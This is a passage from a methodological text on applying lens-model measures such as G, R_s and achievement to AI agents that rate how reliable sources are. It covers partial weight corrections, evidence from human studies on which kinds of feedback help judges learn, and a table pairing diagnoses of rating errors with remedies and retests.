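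Even a partial correction can be worthwhile. If agent A reduced its weight on labels from 0.9 to 0.3 and changed nothing else, its G would rise from 0.37 to 0.76 and its achievement from 0.28 to 0.53. If it ignored labels entirely, its achievement would be 0.64. Its R_s would fall from 0.97 to 0.83 because, without the steady influence of labels, the same amount of random variation would make up a larger share of the total variation in its ratings. Averaging nine runs, which was useless before the correction, would then raise achievement from 0.64 to 0.76 if the random variation were independent across runs.

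### What helps people learn

Research on people also favors giving judges information about the task. Karelaia and Hogarth distinguish *task information*, which tells judges how the cues relate to the criterion, from *cognitive feedback*, which describes the judges' own weights, and *outcome feedback*, which gives the right answer after each judgment. The table shows how much judges' skill apart from the environment (G × R_s) improved in studies with practice.

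| Feedback | G × R_s before practice | Improvement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| Outcome | 0.53 | 0.17 |
| Cognitive | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Task information | 0.35 | 0.35 |

People who received task information improved most, but they also started lowest and so had the most room to improve. When Karelaia and Hogarth controlled for the starting level and other features of the studies, task information was still associated with an extra gain of about 0.1 in G × R_s, but its association with achievement itself was not significant. They found no evidence that outcome or cognitive feedback helped.

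Outcome feedback is weak because one outcome reveals little about a cue. The statistics portal is right half the time, so one correct answer today is a poor reason to trust crests. Finding the environment's weights takes many outcomes and, in effect, a regression. An investigator who has the outcomes can run that regression and give the agent the result, as Weller and Barkett did with the court's decisions. In their results, as in the human ones, describing a model's own weights was less dependable than supplying the policy, though this comparison rests on few models.

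### Retesting after a change

A prompt that strengthens one cue can weaken another, so the retest should measure every weight, including those that were already right. The investigator should change one cue at a time, as in the first test, and use sources that were not used to choose the remedy. If some weights improve and others worsen, G on real sources shows whether the net effect is good. Training needs the same check because when Schuster and colleagues trained a model to resist repetition, its preference for government agencies weakened too. The table lists a remedy and a retest for each diagnosis.

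| Diagnosis | Remedy | Retest |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings vary between identical runs | Average several runs, or use a bootstrapped model if the cue list is complete | Compare achievement with that of single ratings |
| Ratings vary with wording or order | Average over several wordings and balanced orders | Try a wording that was not in the average |
| The agent misreads a cue | State its value plainly, such as "45 out of 50" | Ask for exact values and include ties |
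| The agent reads a cue correctly but neglects it | Restate the cue before the question and add a rule for weighing evidence | Change each cue separately, and compare with irrelevant text of equal length |
| The agent's weights don't match the environment | Supply weights estimated from outcomes, or use that regression directly | Measure G and every weight, including their signs |
| Ratings are too high, too low or too spread out | Shift and rescale them by calculation | Compare their average and spread with the outcomes |
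| Ratings are sound but actions are poor | Calculate the action from the ratings and costs, since supplying probabilities alone repaired few errors | Measure regret |
| The cues no longer predict reliability | Find a new cue or check claims directly | Measure R_e again on recent sources |
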